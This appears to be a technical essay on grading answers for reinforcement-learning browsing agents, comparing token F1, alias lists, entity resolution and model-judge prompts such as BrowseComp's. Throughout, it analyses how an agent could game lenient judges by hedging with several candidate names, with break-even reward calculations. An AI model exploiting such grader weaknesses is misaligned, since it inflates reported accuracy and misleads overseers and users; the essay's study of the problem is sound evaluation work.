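Token F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the key, but shared words are only sometimes a sign of progress. Partial credit can help when no rollout is right, because a reward of 1 or 0 then gives GRPO nothing to learn from, whereas token F1 can still favour the rollouts that came closest. An agent that has found the right family may well be nearer the answer than one that has found nothing. However, Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with a model judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found several cases where the overlap meant little. "June 3, 1943" scored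 0.67 when the key was "2 June 1943", as did "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for the illustrator Lauren McGraw Wagner. In one mathematics question, the answer named the integers modulo 2 and the key named the even integers. The wrong answer scored 1.00 because the two notations use the same symbols in a different order, and token F1 ignores order.

They also list correct answers that scored 0. "Second" failed against "2", "Trojans" against "the Trojan side", and "Eddie Redmayne" against an answer key that omitted the space between his names. "56,000" failed against "56000", presumably because the program replaced the comma with a space instead of deleting it. This split the number into two words, which can decide the whole reward when answers are short.

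### A model's verdict in place of token F1

Wan and colleagues then tested whether a model judge gives a better training reward. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it tools to search the web and read pages. They trained one version on token F1 and the other on verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question for both versions and ran each three times. The training questions came from three sets that are fairly easy for browsing questions, and those in two of the sets often need only one search.

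The evaluation used 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, and a more expensive model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged the answers. The agents trained on model verdicts did substantially better, but the paper shows the gap only in learning curves and doesn't quantify it.

The paper's headline improvement, from 61.4% accuracy for the first agent to 71.1% for the best one, combines four successive changes: the new reward, a different training algorithm, better training questions, and letting the agent recover from formatting errors during the evaluation. The last change raised accuracy from 69.9% to 71.1%, so the other three together added about 8.5 points. Because the new algorithm and the better questions also helped, the new reward must account for less than 8.5 points.

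Part of the gain may come from training and evaluating with similar judges. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed on 97.6% of the answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found Flash-Lite wrong in 15 (too lenient in 4 and too strict in 11). But this check misses errors that both models make. If both accept "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", an agent that learned to hedge would look more accurate in the evaluation as well. Wan and colleagues also read 100 of the evaluation verdicts, which closely matched their own judgement, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely. Rewards from GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, worked about as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on using a Google model in training.

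The choice of evaluation matters too. An agent trained on verdicts can answer "Acton Bell" or write a full sentence without losing reward, and a model judge will pass either answer in the evaluation. Exact match, which Sun and colleagues used, would fail both. Wan and colleagues' use of a model judge seems better, since someone who asks a question cares whether the answer is right, not whether it repeats the key. But the gap they found could be smaller under exact match.

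Flawed answer keys probably affected both rewards, because even a judge that handles names well will reject a right answer if the key is wrong. After comparing the two rewards, Wan and colleagues had a stronger model look for badly formed questions, wrong keys and keys that left out valid answers. It rejected 62% of the original training questions.

The experiment is also weak evidence about hedging on hard questions. The agent trained on token F1 correctly answered 88% of the test questions from Natural Questions and 1.9% of those from BrowseComp. The best agent, after all four changes, answered 6.2% of the BrowseComp questions correctly. The result supports using a model judge instead of token F1 for short factual answers, where most of token F1's mistakes concern spelling, dates and aliases. On a hard question, token F1 gives "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" a fixed half mark, while the judge gives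 it 1 or 0. If the judge accepts such answers more than half the time, hedging earns a higher average reward than it did under token F1.

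## Deciding whether two names mean the same entity

A grader that only compares text rejects "Acton Bell" when the key is "Anne Brontë", because the names are spelled too differently. To accept the pen name and still reject "Emily Brontë", the grader needs data on which person each name refers to. A developer can supply that data in stages, starting with predictable checks that take little compute and using a model judge only for pairs those checks can't settle.

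### From spellings to entities

The first step is normalisation. Besides changing case and removing punctuation, the program can strip accents, so that "Anne Bronte" matches "Anne Brontë", and convert dates to one format, so that "September 8, 2010" matches "8 September 2010". *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the date pair as a failure of plain string matching. Normalisation can't match "Acton Bell", her pen name, to "Anne Brontë", and it sometimes removes too much. A program that drops articles turns the name of the band The The into an empty string, which containment match then finds in every answer.

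Next, the program looks for the normalised answer in the key's list of aliases. This accepts "Rednote" and "Xiaohongshu" but misses "Little Red Book", which the key doesn't list. The whole answer must equal a listed alias. If the alias could appear anywhere in the answer, the check would be a containment match again, and "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" would pass.

The third step is entity resolution, which means finding the database record for the entity that a name refers to. Wikidata, a free database from the organisation that runs Wikipedia, gives each entity an identifier, a main name (label) in each language and a list of other names. If the answer and the key resolve to the same identifier, they match, even if the question writer never thought of the alias. If they clearly resolve to different identifiers, as "Lemon8" and "Xiaohongshu" do, the answer is wrong.

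But one name can belong to several records. In English, "Little Red Book" usually means the collection of Mao Zedong's quotations, so the program has to choose the right record by using the fact that the question asks for an app. Browsing questions can also have answers too obscure to appear in any database, so a missing record is not evidence against an answer.

A model judge handles whatever is left, such as names without a record and answers phrased as descriptions. It may miss an obscure alias or accept a closely related entity. Some recent prompts try to prevent the second error. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes the alias list and tells the judge to accept abbreviations and other date formats, but to reject related entities and broader or narrower answers. If the judge finds a case ambiguous, the answer scores as incorrect. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) also instructs its judge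 to reject an answer when unsure. Both rules reduce false positives but increase false negatives. The earlier steps limit that increase because they settle the common aliases before the judge is involved.

### Variants and near misses

The table sets common kinds of variation beside a near miss, a different entity or value that a careless grader might accept.

| Variation | Should match | Near miss that should fail |
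|---|---|---|
| Transliteration | "Tchaikovsky" and "Chaikovsky" | Boris Tchaikovsky, a later composer |
| Translation | "小红书" and "Little Red Book" | The book of Mao's quotations |
| Former name | "Sun Life Stadium" and "Joe Robbie Stadium" | The Orange Bowl, the same team's earlier home |
| Abbreviation | "IBM" and "International Business Machines" | Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM |
| Pen name | "Anne Brontë" and "Acton Bell" | "Ellis Bell", Emily Brontë's pen name |
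| Omitted middle name | "Timothy Donald Cook" and "Tim Cook" | Tim Cook, a Canadian military historian |
| Translated title | The film "The Guns of Navarone" and "Die Kanonen von Navarone" | The novel behind the film |
| Place with its region | "Quebec City" and "Quebec City, Quebec" | "Quebec", the province |
| Date format | "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010" | "August 9, 2010", the American reading of 8/9/2010 |
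| Unit | "1.5 km" and "1,500 m" | "1.5 miles" |

Many near misses look more like the answer key than the right answer does. For example, "Ellis Bell" shares a word with "Acton Bell". The two Tim Cooks share a whole name, so a judge can tell them apart only by using the question or the rest of the response.

An answer can also leave out parts of the key that the question doesn't ask for. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version of an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions, instructs its judge to accept "San Francisco" when the key is "San Francisco, California", because the question asks only which city OpenAI's headquarters is in.

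*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) counts an answer as a valid replacement for the reference answer if, given the question, it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. The relation is one-way. If the reference for a typical feature of Southern California's weather is "infrequent rain", then "rain" fails because it drops the important word "infrequent". But "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question already asks which teachers are retiring.

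### Where aliases come from

TriviaQA, a set of 95,000 trivia questions with answers, was an early large source of alias lists. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) found that about 93% of a sample of its answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, which makes it easy to look up other names for them. According to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017), the dataset has about 16 aliases per answer entity, taken from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. *CHORD* (2026), which tests methods for detecting false statements by models, still uses these lists as its reference answers.

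Wikipedia's redirects are another source of aliases. A redirect sends readers from one title to an article under another, and the first title is often a former name, an abbreviation or a common misspelling. But redirects exist to help readers find articles, so some connect different entities. A song's title may redirect to the album that contains it, and a program that treats every redirect as an alias would then accept the album's name when the correct answer is the song.

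Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much longer lists of accepted answers help. In one example, a model answered "Tim Cook" to a question about Apple's chief executive and was marked wrong because the key was "Timothy Donald Cook". They added aliases from Freebase, a database that Google closed in 2016, to the keys of two question sets, and used the existing Wikipedia aliases for TriviaQA. They then took 50 answers per set that only the longer list accepted and checked them by hand.

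| Question set | Forms per key, before and after | Exact-match score, before and after | New acceptances judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 and 13.0 | 34.9% and 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 and 14.0 | 49.9% and 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 and 5.6 | 18.9% and 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

Only one of the 50 newly accepted answers on Natural Questions was judged wrong, so false aliases account for about 0.03 points of the 1.5-point gain. The longer alias lists are clearly better for measuring accuracy.

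A developer can also ask a model to propose aliases before training starts. *Debate to Align* (2026) takes a related approach to matching database records, giving one model the sole job of comparing names, including translations, abbreviations, nicknames and historical names. Because different entities can share a name, a proposed alias should be added to the answer key only if it also resolves to the key's entity.

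Models' answers can reveal missing aliases too. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about English and Kiswahili. While building the test, they noticed that many models consistently gave the same valid synonym, which the answer key lacked. A native Kiswahili speaker later edited ten questions, mostly to add valid answers that the question-writing model had missed. Complete keys mattered because the judges could accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, but not synonyms missing from the key. Three judges from different companies all agreed on 97.0% of the short answers in Kiswahili and 92.1% in English, but they would also agree when rejecting a valid synonym that the key lacked.

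Reinforcement learning produces similar evidence with no extra work, because many rollouts may end in the same unlisted name. That name should be checked before it is added to the key, since the rollouts all come from one agent and may share one mistake. If eight of them wrongly answer "Lemon8", adding it to the key would reward that mistake in every later attempt.

### Aliases that accept too much

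Si and colleagues also used the longer lists to find more training text, counting a passage as containing the answer if it contained any alias. Of 50 passages per dataset that qualified only because of an alias, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and 31 for SQuAD. The SQuAD aliases were much less reliable here than in the evaluation, where 47 of 50 acceptances were correct.

The likely reason is that the two uses tested different strings. In the evaluation, a model had tried to answer the question, so a match with an alias usually meant it had succeeded. In the search for passages, the program matched aliases against any text, even if it had nothing to do with the question. For example, one question asked for the number of reclassified groups in a biological study, and its key was "3". The program accepted a passage because it mentioned the "APG III system", a plant classification.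 As with a judge's errors, the aliases' error rate in an ordinary evaluation may understate the errors an agent finds in training.

Si and colleagues describe two other errors that would let an agent earn the reward without searching, by repeating a name from the question. One question asks in which city in France a torch relay started, and the alias list for "Paris" included "France". Another asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The answer key is "the people's club", but the alias list included "Everton F. C.".

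A program can catch many such cases before training by flagging every alias that already appears in the question. It can also flag an alias whose record is of the wrong type, such as a country when the question asks for a city. Questions about names need separate treatment, because "Everton F. C." is a good alias when a question asks for the club but not when it asks for the club's nickname.

### How well automatic judges match people

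Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many right answers exact match rejects. They asked 12 systems 301 questions from Natural Questions and had people judge the answers. With no example answers in its prompt, InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. Across all 12 systems, people accepted 493 answers that exact match rejected.

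Only 9.3% of those 493 answers were other names for the same entity, so even a perfect alias list would have recovered no more than that. Another 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers, 15.0% were more or less specific than the key, and about 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong key. The share of alternative names is probably higher for browsing questions, because their writers choose a single entity with a short name.

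Bulian and colleagues trained a small classifier, BEM, instead of using rules. They collected about 23,000 human ratings of answers that didn't exactly match the reference, and the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. BEM's judgments matched the human ones on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 76.0% for token F1, or 82.9% with a better cut-off. Removing the question from BEM's input lowered its accuracy in a related test from 90.7% to 89.3%, so the judgment on most pairs didn't depend on the question.

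However, BEM generally accepted extra detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even when it might be invented. It could accept "Timothy James Cook" as a match for "Tim Cook". Kamalloo and colleagues also tested this kind of error, using 47 InstructGPT answers that contained unsupported claims and that people had rejected. The table compares how often three judges accepted those answers with how often they rejected the 493 correct answers.

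| Judge | Right answers rejected, of 493 | Unsupported answers accepted, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 217 | 18 |
| InstructGPT | 149 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 137 | 9 |

GPT-4 rejected nearly as many right answers as InstructGPT but accepted less than a third as many unsupported ones. A better judge can therefore accept fewer unsupported answers without rejecting more right ones. These judges date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones should make fewer errors of both kinds.

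Researchers later looked for cheaper judges. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted the rules of professional quiz contests and trained a classifier of less than one megabyte to follow them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a judge with 4 billion parameters to one with 235 billion and found that their judgement accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter, especially about less obvious rewordings. Used as a training reward, it would discourage unusual but correct names.

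Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier with 210 million parameters on about a million examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a larger model's verdict. People checked 3,212 of the larger model's verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and questions about a given passage. The passage questions are the most like browsing questions, because their answers are often names, dates or short phrases. The table shows how often each method agreed with the larger model on four sets of passage questions.

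| Question set | Pattern and word matching | Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

The classifier did best on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, which supplied some of its training examples. Gemma-3 was more accurate on CoQA and DROP, which supplied none. The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor, so it is attractive for training runs with many rollouts. But disagreement on roughly one answer in ten is a lot for a reward. A small classifier also can store few facts such as Anne Brontë's pen name, and matching passages to answers barely tests that knowledge.

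The hardest cases are different entities with similar records. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of two database records called "The Fast and the Furious", with the same director. One is for the 2001 film and the other is for the whole series. A model that saw both records predicted a match with a confidence of 8 out of 10.

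Three models also scored pairs of entities that a matching program had linked and pairs that it hadn't. With the better of two matching programs, the models scored a linked pair above an unlinked one 98% to 100% of the time on general knowledge. But this test was easy because the unlinked pairs were random combinations of entities. In a separate check that included some deliberately similar pairs, even the two human annotators together scored only 82.7% of the non-matching pairs as clearly different.

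The models did much worse when they saw the program's decision and had to rate whether it was right. In some conditions, they rated wrong decisions higher than right ones. Ravideshik and Kejriwal caution that this setup changed the models' task as well as the information they had. Still, a developer who uses a second judge to check an alias has reason to ask it directly whether the names match, without showing it the first judge's verdict.

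### Tolerance for each question

Whether two numbers match depends on how precisely anyone can know the quantity. Haas and colleagues dropped a general instruction that numbers must agree to the last significant figure and instead wrote an acceptable range into each numeric key. They sorted 201 such keys into four classes.

| Class | Typical contents | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | None set | 8% |
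| Exact | Counts up to 50 and values fixed by definition | 0 | 44% |
| Small margin | Measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Large margin | Measurements and totals above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |

The answer key for the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 changed from 8,282 to a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. The agent still can't answer with a range, so "more than 50k" doesn't count as an attempt.

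A fixed percentage margin would suit some questions badly. Lilongwe's longitude is 33.7738 degrees, and 1% of that is about 36 kilometres. Haas and colleagues instead accept a range less than five kilometres wide. Their 5% margin for Edinburgh Castle's visitors in 2018 seems too generous, because the question asks for the exact number, 2,111,578, and a rough guess of 2.1 million would pass.

Names and descriptions need tolerances too, and a checklist can state them. A model wrote some of the questions for WebPuzzle, DeepDiver's training set, along with a checklist for each answer. The checklist separated the parts that must be right from those that may be looser, and could set an allowed error for a number. Shi and colleagues gave DeepDiver's strict grader the question, the reference answer, the checklist and the response. The response had to agree with the reference answer and meet the checklist's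 requirements.

For the Xiaohongshu riddle, a checklist might require the app itself, accept any of its names in any language, and reject its parent company. For the Halloween ticket, it might require exactly 149 yuan but accept "RMB" in place of "yuan". The 1% margin for numbers of that size would make no sense here, because a ticket has a printed price.

A checklist helps only if the judge follows it. The strict grader used three differently worded prompts and required two verdicts of correct. Two of the prompts told the judge to use the checklist's allowed error, but the third told it to accept slight errors in any calculated result. An answer of 150 yuan might pass under the third prompt, though it would still need a second verdict of correct. If the checklist is wrong, the error affects all three verdicts in every rollout.

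### One entity or two

A response with two names may give one answer or two, and the connecting words are an unreliable way to tell which.

| Final answer | What the wording suggests | Entities named |
|---|---|---|
| "Rednote, also called Xiaohongshu" | One answer | 1 |
| "Rednote or Xiaohongshu" | Two answers | 1 |
| "Rednote or Lemon8" | Two answers | 2 |
| "Rednote, also called Lemon8" | One answer | 2 |

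The last row is the dangerous one because, if the judge trusts the phrase "also called", an agent can use it to join any two candidates and avoid a rule against "or". The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses a rule based on meaning rather than wording. Each listed alias counts as a full answer, but a response fails if it gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one.

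A grader can apply that line by resolving each name separately:

1. List the names that the response offers as answers. Leave out names that it rejects, as in "Rednote, not Lemon8", and names that only locate the answer, as "California" does in "San Francisco, California".
2. Resolve each remaining name to an entity, using the question to choose between namesakes.
3. Count the different entities. If there is one, compare it with the key. If there are two or more, the response contains several answers, even if one of them is right.

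A database may have several records for what a question treats as one entity. Ravideshik and Kejriwal matched two medical vocabularies and found that one concept in the first could correspond to several in the second, which draws finer distinctions. Similarly, a database might have separate records for the Xiaohongshu app and the company behind it, so a program that counted records would find two answers in "Rednote, also called Xiaohongshu".

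When the records are missing or too finely divided, a model judge can answer the simpler question of whether one name could be right while the other is wrong. For "Rednote" and "Xiaohongshu" the answer is no, because the riddle asks for an app and both names refer to the same one. For "Rednote" and "Lemon8" the answer is yes. The judge doesn't need the answer key for this, so it can decide before it knows whether either name is correct.

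## How model judges come to accept hedged and vague answers

OpenAI's prompt for BrowseComp's judge gives it the answer key in the same message as the response, before it has written down what the agent's answer is, even though a judge can count the entities in a response without the key. Several later benchmarks and papers reuse this prompt or a rewritten version of it, and small changes in wording can determine whether a hedged answer such as "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" passes.

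### The BrowseComp judge prompt, field by field

Zhou and colleagues used the prompt for BrowseComp-ZH and reprinted it in full. The judge gets the question, the response and the answer key, and fills in four fields in a fixed order: the agent's final answer, the judge's reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict, and the agent's stated confidence.

In the first field, the judge copies out the "final exact answer", or writes "None" if the response has no exact, final answer. The prompt has no rule for a response that offers two answers, such as "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", so a judge could handle it in any of three ways.

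| Entry in the first field | Comparison with the key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "None" | Nothing to compare | No |
| "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" | Two names against one | No, because the answer is ambiguous |
| "Xiaohongshu" | The names match | Yes |

The last entry drops the hedge. A judge would have no basis for choosing Xiaohongshu over Lemon8 without the key, but it can use the key to pick the name that matches. This is easy to overlook because the key appears below the instruction for the first field, and a person filling in the form from top to bottom might extract the answer before reading the key. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the key can influence even the first field.

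The second field then covers only "meaningful differences" between the extracted answer and the key. The judge must not comment on the background, try to solve the problem or argue for another answer. These limits are meant to stop the judge from replacing the key with its own guess, but they also discourage it from pointing out that the response offered Lemon8 as well.

In the third field, the judge answers yes if the extracted answer matches the key or, for numbers, falls within a small margin of error. Otherwise it answers no, including "if there is any inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". The prompt doesn't specify where the ambiguity has to be. If it has to be in the extracted answer, the rule no longer applies once the judge has extracted "Xiaohongshu", because a single name isn't ambiguous. If it can be anywhere in the response, the judge should look back at the response, see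 the second name and answer no. Two judges could therefore follow the same prompt and grade the same hedged answer differently.

The narrower reading can be put into the break-even calculation. Among lists that contain the right name, let $e$ be the share from which the judge extracts only that name, and $l$ the share that it copies out whole. If it accepts a fraction $v$ of the lists it has copied whole, its acceptance rate is

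$$a = e + l\,v$$

Suppose that $e = 0.55$ and $l = 0.35$, and that the judge writes "None" for the remaining 10%. Even if the ambiguity rule works perfectly on whole lists, so that $v = 0$, the judge accepts 55% of the lists. The agent with candidates at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 then earns 0.44 on average by listing all three, but only 0.40 by giving its best guess. A stricter rule about ambiguous extracted answers can't change this, because extraction has already removed the hedge before the rule applies.

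The fourth field has no effect on the verdict. Benchmarks use the stated confidence to calculate a separate calibration error, the average gap between how confident an agent was and how often it was right. This measure doesn't detect hedging either. If the same agent lists three names and states 80% confidence that one of them is right, it will look perfectly calibrated under a judge that accepts every list containing the right name.

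Other kinds of hedge also contain a name that matches the key. Suppose the key is "Xiaohongshu". In "Most likely Lemon8, but possibly Xiaohongshu or Bilibili", the final answer is Lemon8, so the judge should answer no. If an agent names Xiaohongshu but then writes that the evidence is too thin to name any app, the judge should enter "None". In both cases, a judge looking for a match can still extract "Xiaohongshu".

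Vague answers are less likely to pass under this prompt. "A Chinese social media app" doesn't name an app, so the judge can only copy the description or write "None", and neither is equivalent to the name of a specific app. Numbers are less clear-cut. The prompt allows a margin of error but doesn't say how large, and it doesn't mention ranges, so the judge has to decide whether "between 100 and 200 yuan" is close enough to 149.

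Zhou and colleagues extracted answers with regular expressions, which run without the answer key and so can't be used to pick the matching name from a list. A judge that sees only the extracted line also can't accept a wrong answer because of a correct name elsewhere in the agent's explanation. But if that line reads "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", the judge is still prompted to extract an answer from it and can drop the second name.

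### How later versions changed the wording

*LiveBrowseComp* describes a judge that allows abbreviations and aliases but rejects imprecise or partially correct answers. The second rule would help against hedged and vague answers, but the printed prompt is BrowseComp's, which has only general wording and states neither rule. The published method for reading the verdict doesn't match the prompt either. It counts output beginning with "A" as correct and "B" as incorrect, while the prompt requires "yes" or "no". The paper's description is therefore a poor guide to how strict the judge was.

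Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) used a judge prompt with a much larger change when they tested *DAGent*, a system that splits a research question into smaller searches, on BrowseComp-Plus. The prompt's first two fields are the same as BrowseComp's, but the third allows a yes when the extracted answer "contains all the essential information" from the key. It also lists differences to ignore, such as middle names, honorifics, accents, "FC" after a football club's name and "extra descriptive context". The judge should answer no "only if" the extracted answer is factually incorrect, lacks essential identifying information or contradicts the key.

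This rule passes a response unless the judge finds one of three faults, whereas BrowseComp's wording fails a response unless it matches the key. "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" contains all the essential information in the key, is true because the app is one of the two, and doesn't contradict the key. A judge could copy out both names, apply the rule exactly as written and answer yes. Under this rule, $v$ in the formula above rises from near 0 towards 1. At $v = 0.9$, the example judge would accept 86.5% of lists instead of 55%, and the agent's expected reward for listing three candidates would rise from 0.44 to 0.69.

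The list of differences to ignore prevents some false negatives. "Anne Bronte" now clearly matches "Anne Brontë", and "Tim Cook" matches "Timothy Donald Cook". But the list doesn't mention pen names or translations, so accepting "Acton Bell" or "Little Red Book" still depends on whether the judge recognizes them. The new wording is far more lenient towards hedges but does little for the aliases that judges are most likely to miss. Vague answers should still fail, because "a Chinese social media app" doesn't identify the app.

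*ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training search agents to manage limited memory, used a shorter prompt for the same benchmark. The prompt lets the extracted answer be "more detailed" than the key, provided that any added detail is true. That seems sensible when the key is "San Francisco" and the answer is "San Francisco, California". With a hedge such as "or Lemon8", the judge has to decide whether the hedge counts as additional information and, if so, whether it is incorrect. The prompt has no rule about ambiguity for deciding this. The judge also can't search, so it may be unable to check an added detail that is missing from the key.

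Two other papers shortened the prompt further. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, a set of 423 browsing questions in 13 languages, reduced the third field to "yes or no" and told the judge to focus "only on meaningful differences". They also removed the rule about ambiguity and the margin for numbers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph*, took their BrowseComp-Plus prompt from an earlier project called AgentScaling. It tells the judge to answer yes if the extracted answer matches the key and no otherwise, without explaining what counts as a match. A program then gives a score of 1 if the judge's output contains the exact text "correct: yes", so a right answer scores 0 if the judge writes "Correct: Yes" with capitals.

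The table shows the result for "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" under each version when the judge copies out both names. If the judge extracts only "Xiaohongshu", the answer can pass under all of them.

| Version | Judge | Words that decide the case | Verdict on both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | "No" for any ambiguity | Reject |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | GPT-OSS | "No" for any ambiguity | Reject |
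| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases | "No" only for three faults | Accept |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | More detail allowed if correct | Unclear |
| Aji and colleagues | The model that wrote the answer | "Yes or no" | Unclear |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "Yes" for a match, otherwise "no" | Reject, if a match means equivalence |

Three of these papers report accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, each with different wording and a different judge, so their scores are not directly comparable even when the questions are the same. Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, used GPT-4.1. The problem can also arise within one paper. Liu and colleagues also tested their system on a Chinese benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, whose judge must still answer no if there is any ambiguity. An agent that hedged equally often on both benchmarks could lose points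 on only one of them.

Comparisons between methods in a single paper are safer because the same judge grades them all. They can still mislead if one method hedges more than another, especially when the scores are close. Lin and colleagues' method scored 2.78 percentage points higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the best competing method, a difference of about three answers on their 100 test questions.

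Lin and colleagues also used the judge's scores to improve their system, so the judge's errors matter more than they would in a one-off test. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and revises the rules by which several agents work together. It tests proposed rules over up to 20 rounds and keeps those that raise the score. For BrowseComp-Plus, a proposal had to raise the average score on 20 validation questions by at least 0.075, or 1.5 more correct answers. If the judge accepted hedges, a rule that led the agents to name a second candidate could pass this check by getting just two more answers accepted. Lin and colleagues don't report that this happened, but a method like theirs can select for a lenient judge's approval without reinforcement learning.

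### Agreement between judges of browsing answers

Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 disagree on fewer than 1% of BrowseComp-Plus verdicts, and that people checked the benchmark's model verdicts and found them reliable. (Chen and colleagues' figure of over 80% agreement measures how well their annotators agreed when labelling the supporting documents, not agreement on verdicts.) These results are encouraging for ordinary answers, but they don't measure how often the judges accepted a hedge, and a check of verdicts under one prompt may not apply to a rewritten one.

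Aji and colleagues published a more detailed comparison. In their main results, each model graded its own answers in a fresh context containing the question, the complete response and all accepted forms of the answer key. They then had three other models regrade 3,384 stored responses with the same prompt. The original judges had accepted 723 and rejected 2,661.

| Second judge | Accepted answers it rejected | Rejected answers it accepted | Overall agreement |
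|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3 | 20 | 99.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28 | 11 | 98.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34 | 7 | 98.8% |

The choice of judge changed overall accuracy by at most 0.80 percentage points, so self-grading doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. But the difficulty of the questions inflates the agreement figures. The original judges marked nearly four fifths of the responses wrong, and most of those probably gave an answer that any judge would reject. Leniency matters most among the 723 answers they accepted, and Kimi K2 Thinking rejected 4.7% of those.

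Even complete disagreement about hedges could go unnoticed in these figures. Suppose 30 of the 3,384 responses were lists containing the right name, and one judge accepted them all while another rejected them all. If the judges agreed on everything else, their overall agreement would still be 99.1%. The share of those 30 lists that a judge accepts is the figure that matters for a training reward, because it is the acceptance rate in the break-even calculation. It could be anywhere from 0% to 100% without much effect on the benchmark score, but if it is high, training could make such lists far more common.

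Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the judges share. The judges in Aji and colleagues' study all saw the key and worked from the same short prompt, which has no rule about ambiguity. If each of them picked "Xiaohongshu" out of "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", they would agree perfectly. Aji and colleagues argue that self-grading adds little bias because the keys are short and unambiguous. That is a good reason to expect judges to agree on responses that commit to one answer, but a hedged response can still be ambiguous when the key is not.

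These comparisons show that capable models usually reach the same verdict on the answers that agents currently give. They don't estimate how often a judge accepts hedged browsing answers, because none of them tested this directly. A direct test would report verdicts separately for responses that people had already labelled as hedged, some of which contained the right name.

### Evidence from other tasks

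Kamalloo and colleagues made the closest measurement of this leniency, using easier factual questions. As judges, InstructGPT accepted most of the answers that contained unsupported claims, and GPT-4 accepted about a fifth of them. These rates can't be applied to hedged answers, because inventing a detail is a different fault from offering a second candidate answer.

Hedging itself appears in *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Some questions are deliberately ambiguous. Each of these appears twice, and the simulated user means something different each time. The model can ask the user what they meant. A query counts as correct if it is equivalent to the reference query for the intended meaning.

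One of Sullutrone and colleagues' example databases stores both a personal and an institutional email address for every student. A request for "students' email addresses" could mean either, so a query that returns only one column satisfies only the users who meant that one. They note that an answer given without asking which is meant can serve both kinds of user only if it hedges by returning both columns. The grading here compares database queries and doesn't rely on a model reading prose, so graders other than language models can also reward a hedge.

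You can't tell from the overall scores how much these hedges contributed. A model that neither asks nor hedges can be right for at most one of the two users, so its accuracy on ambiguous questions can't exceed 50%. The table gives averages over the ten models tested, all of which were told what kind of ambiguity each question contained.

| Condition | First set of databases | Second set of databases |
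|---|---|---|
| Model must answer without asking | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Model may ask the user | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Model learns the intended meaning in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The scores in the first row are far below 50%, so some of the correct answers could be hedges that can't be detected from the average. The scores also show that asking is much more useful than guessing.

A browsing agent's hedge is harder to defend than a database query with two columns. The person who asked for email addresses might have meant either kind, and both columns contain true information about the students. The Xiaohongshu riddle has only one meaning, and Lemon8 is wrong. The agent could rule it out by searching further, without asking the user to clarify. *ABISS* therefore supports the idea that a grader can reward an answer for covering several possibilities, but it doesn't indicate how often a BrowseComp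 judge would do so.

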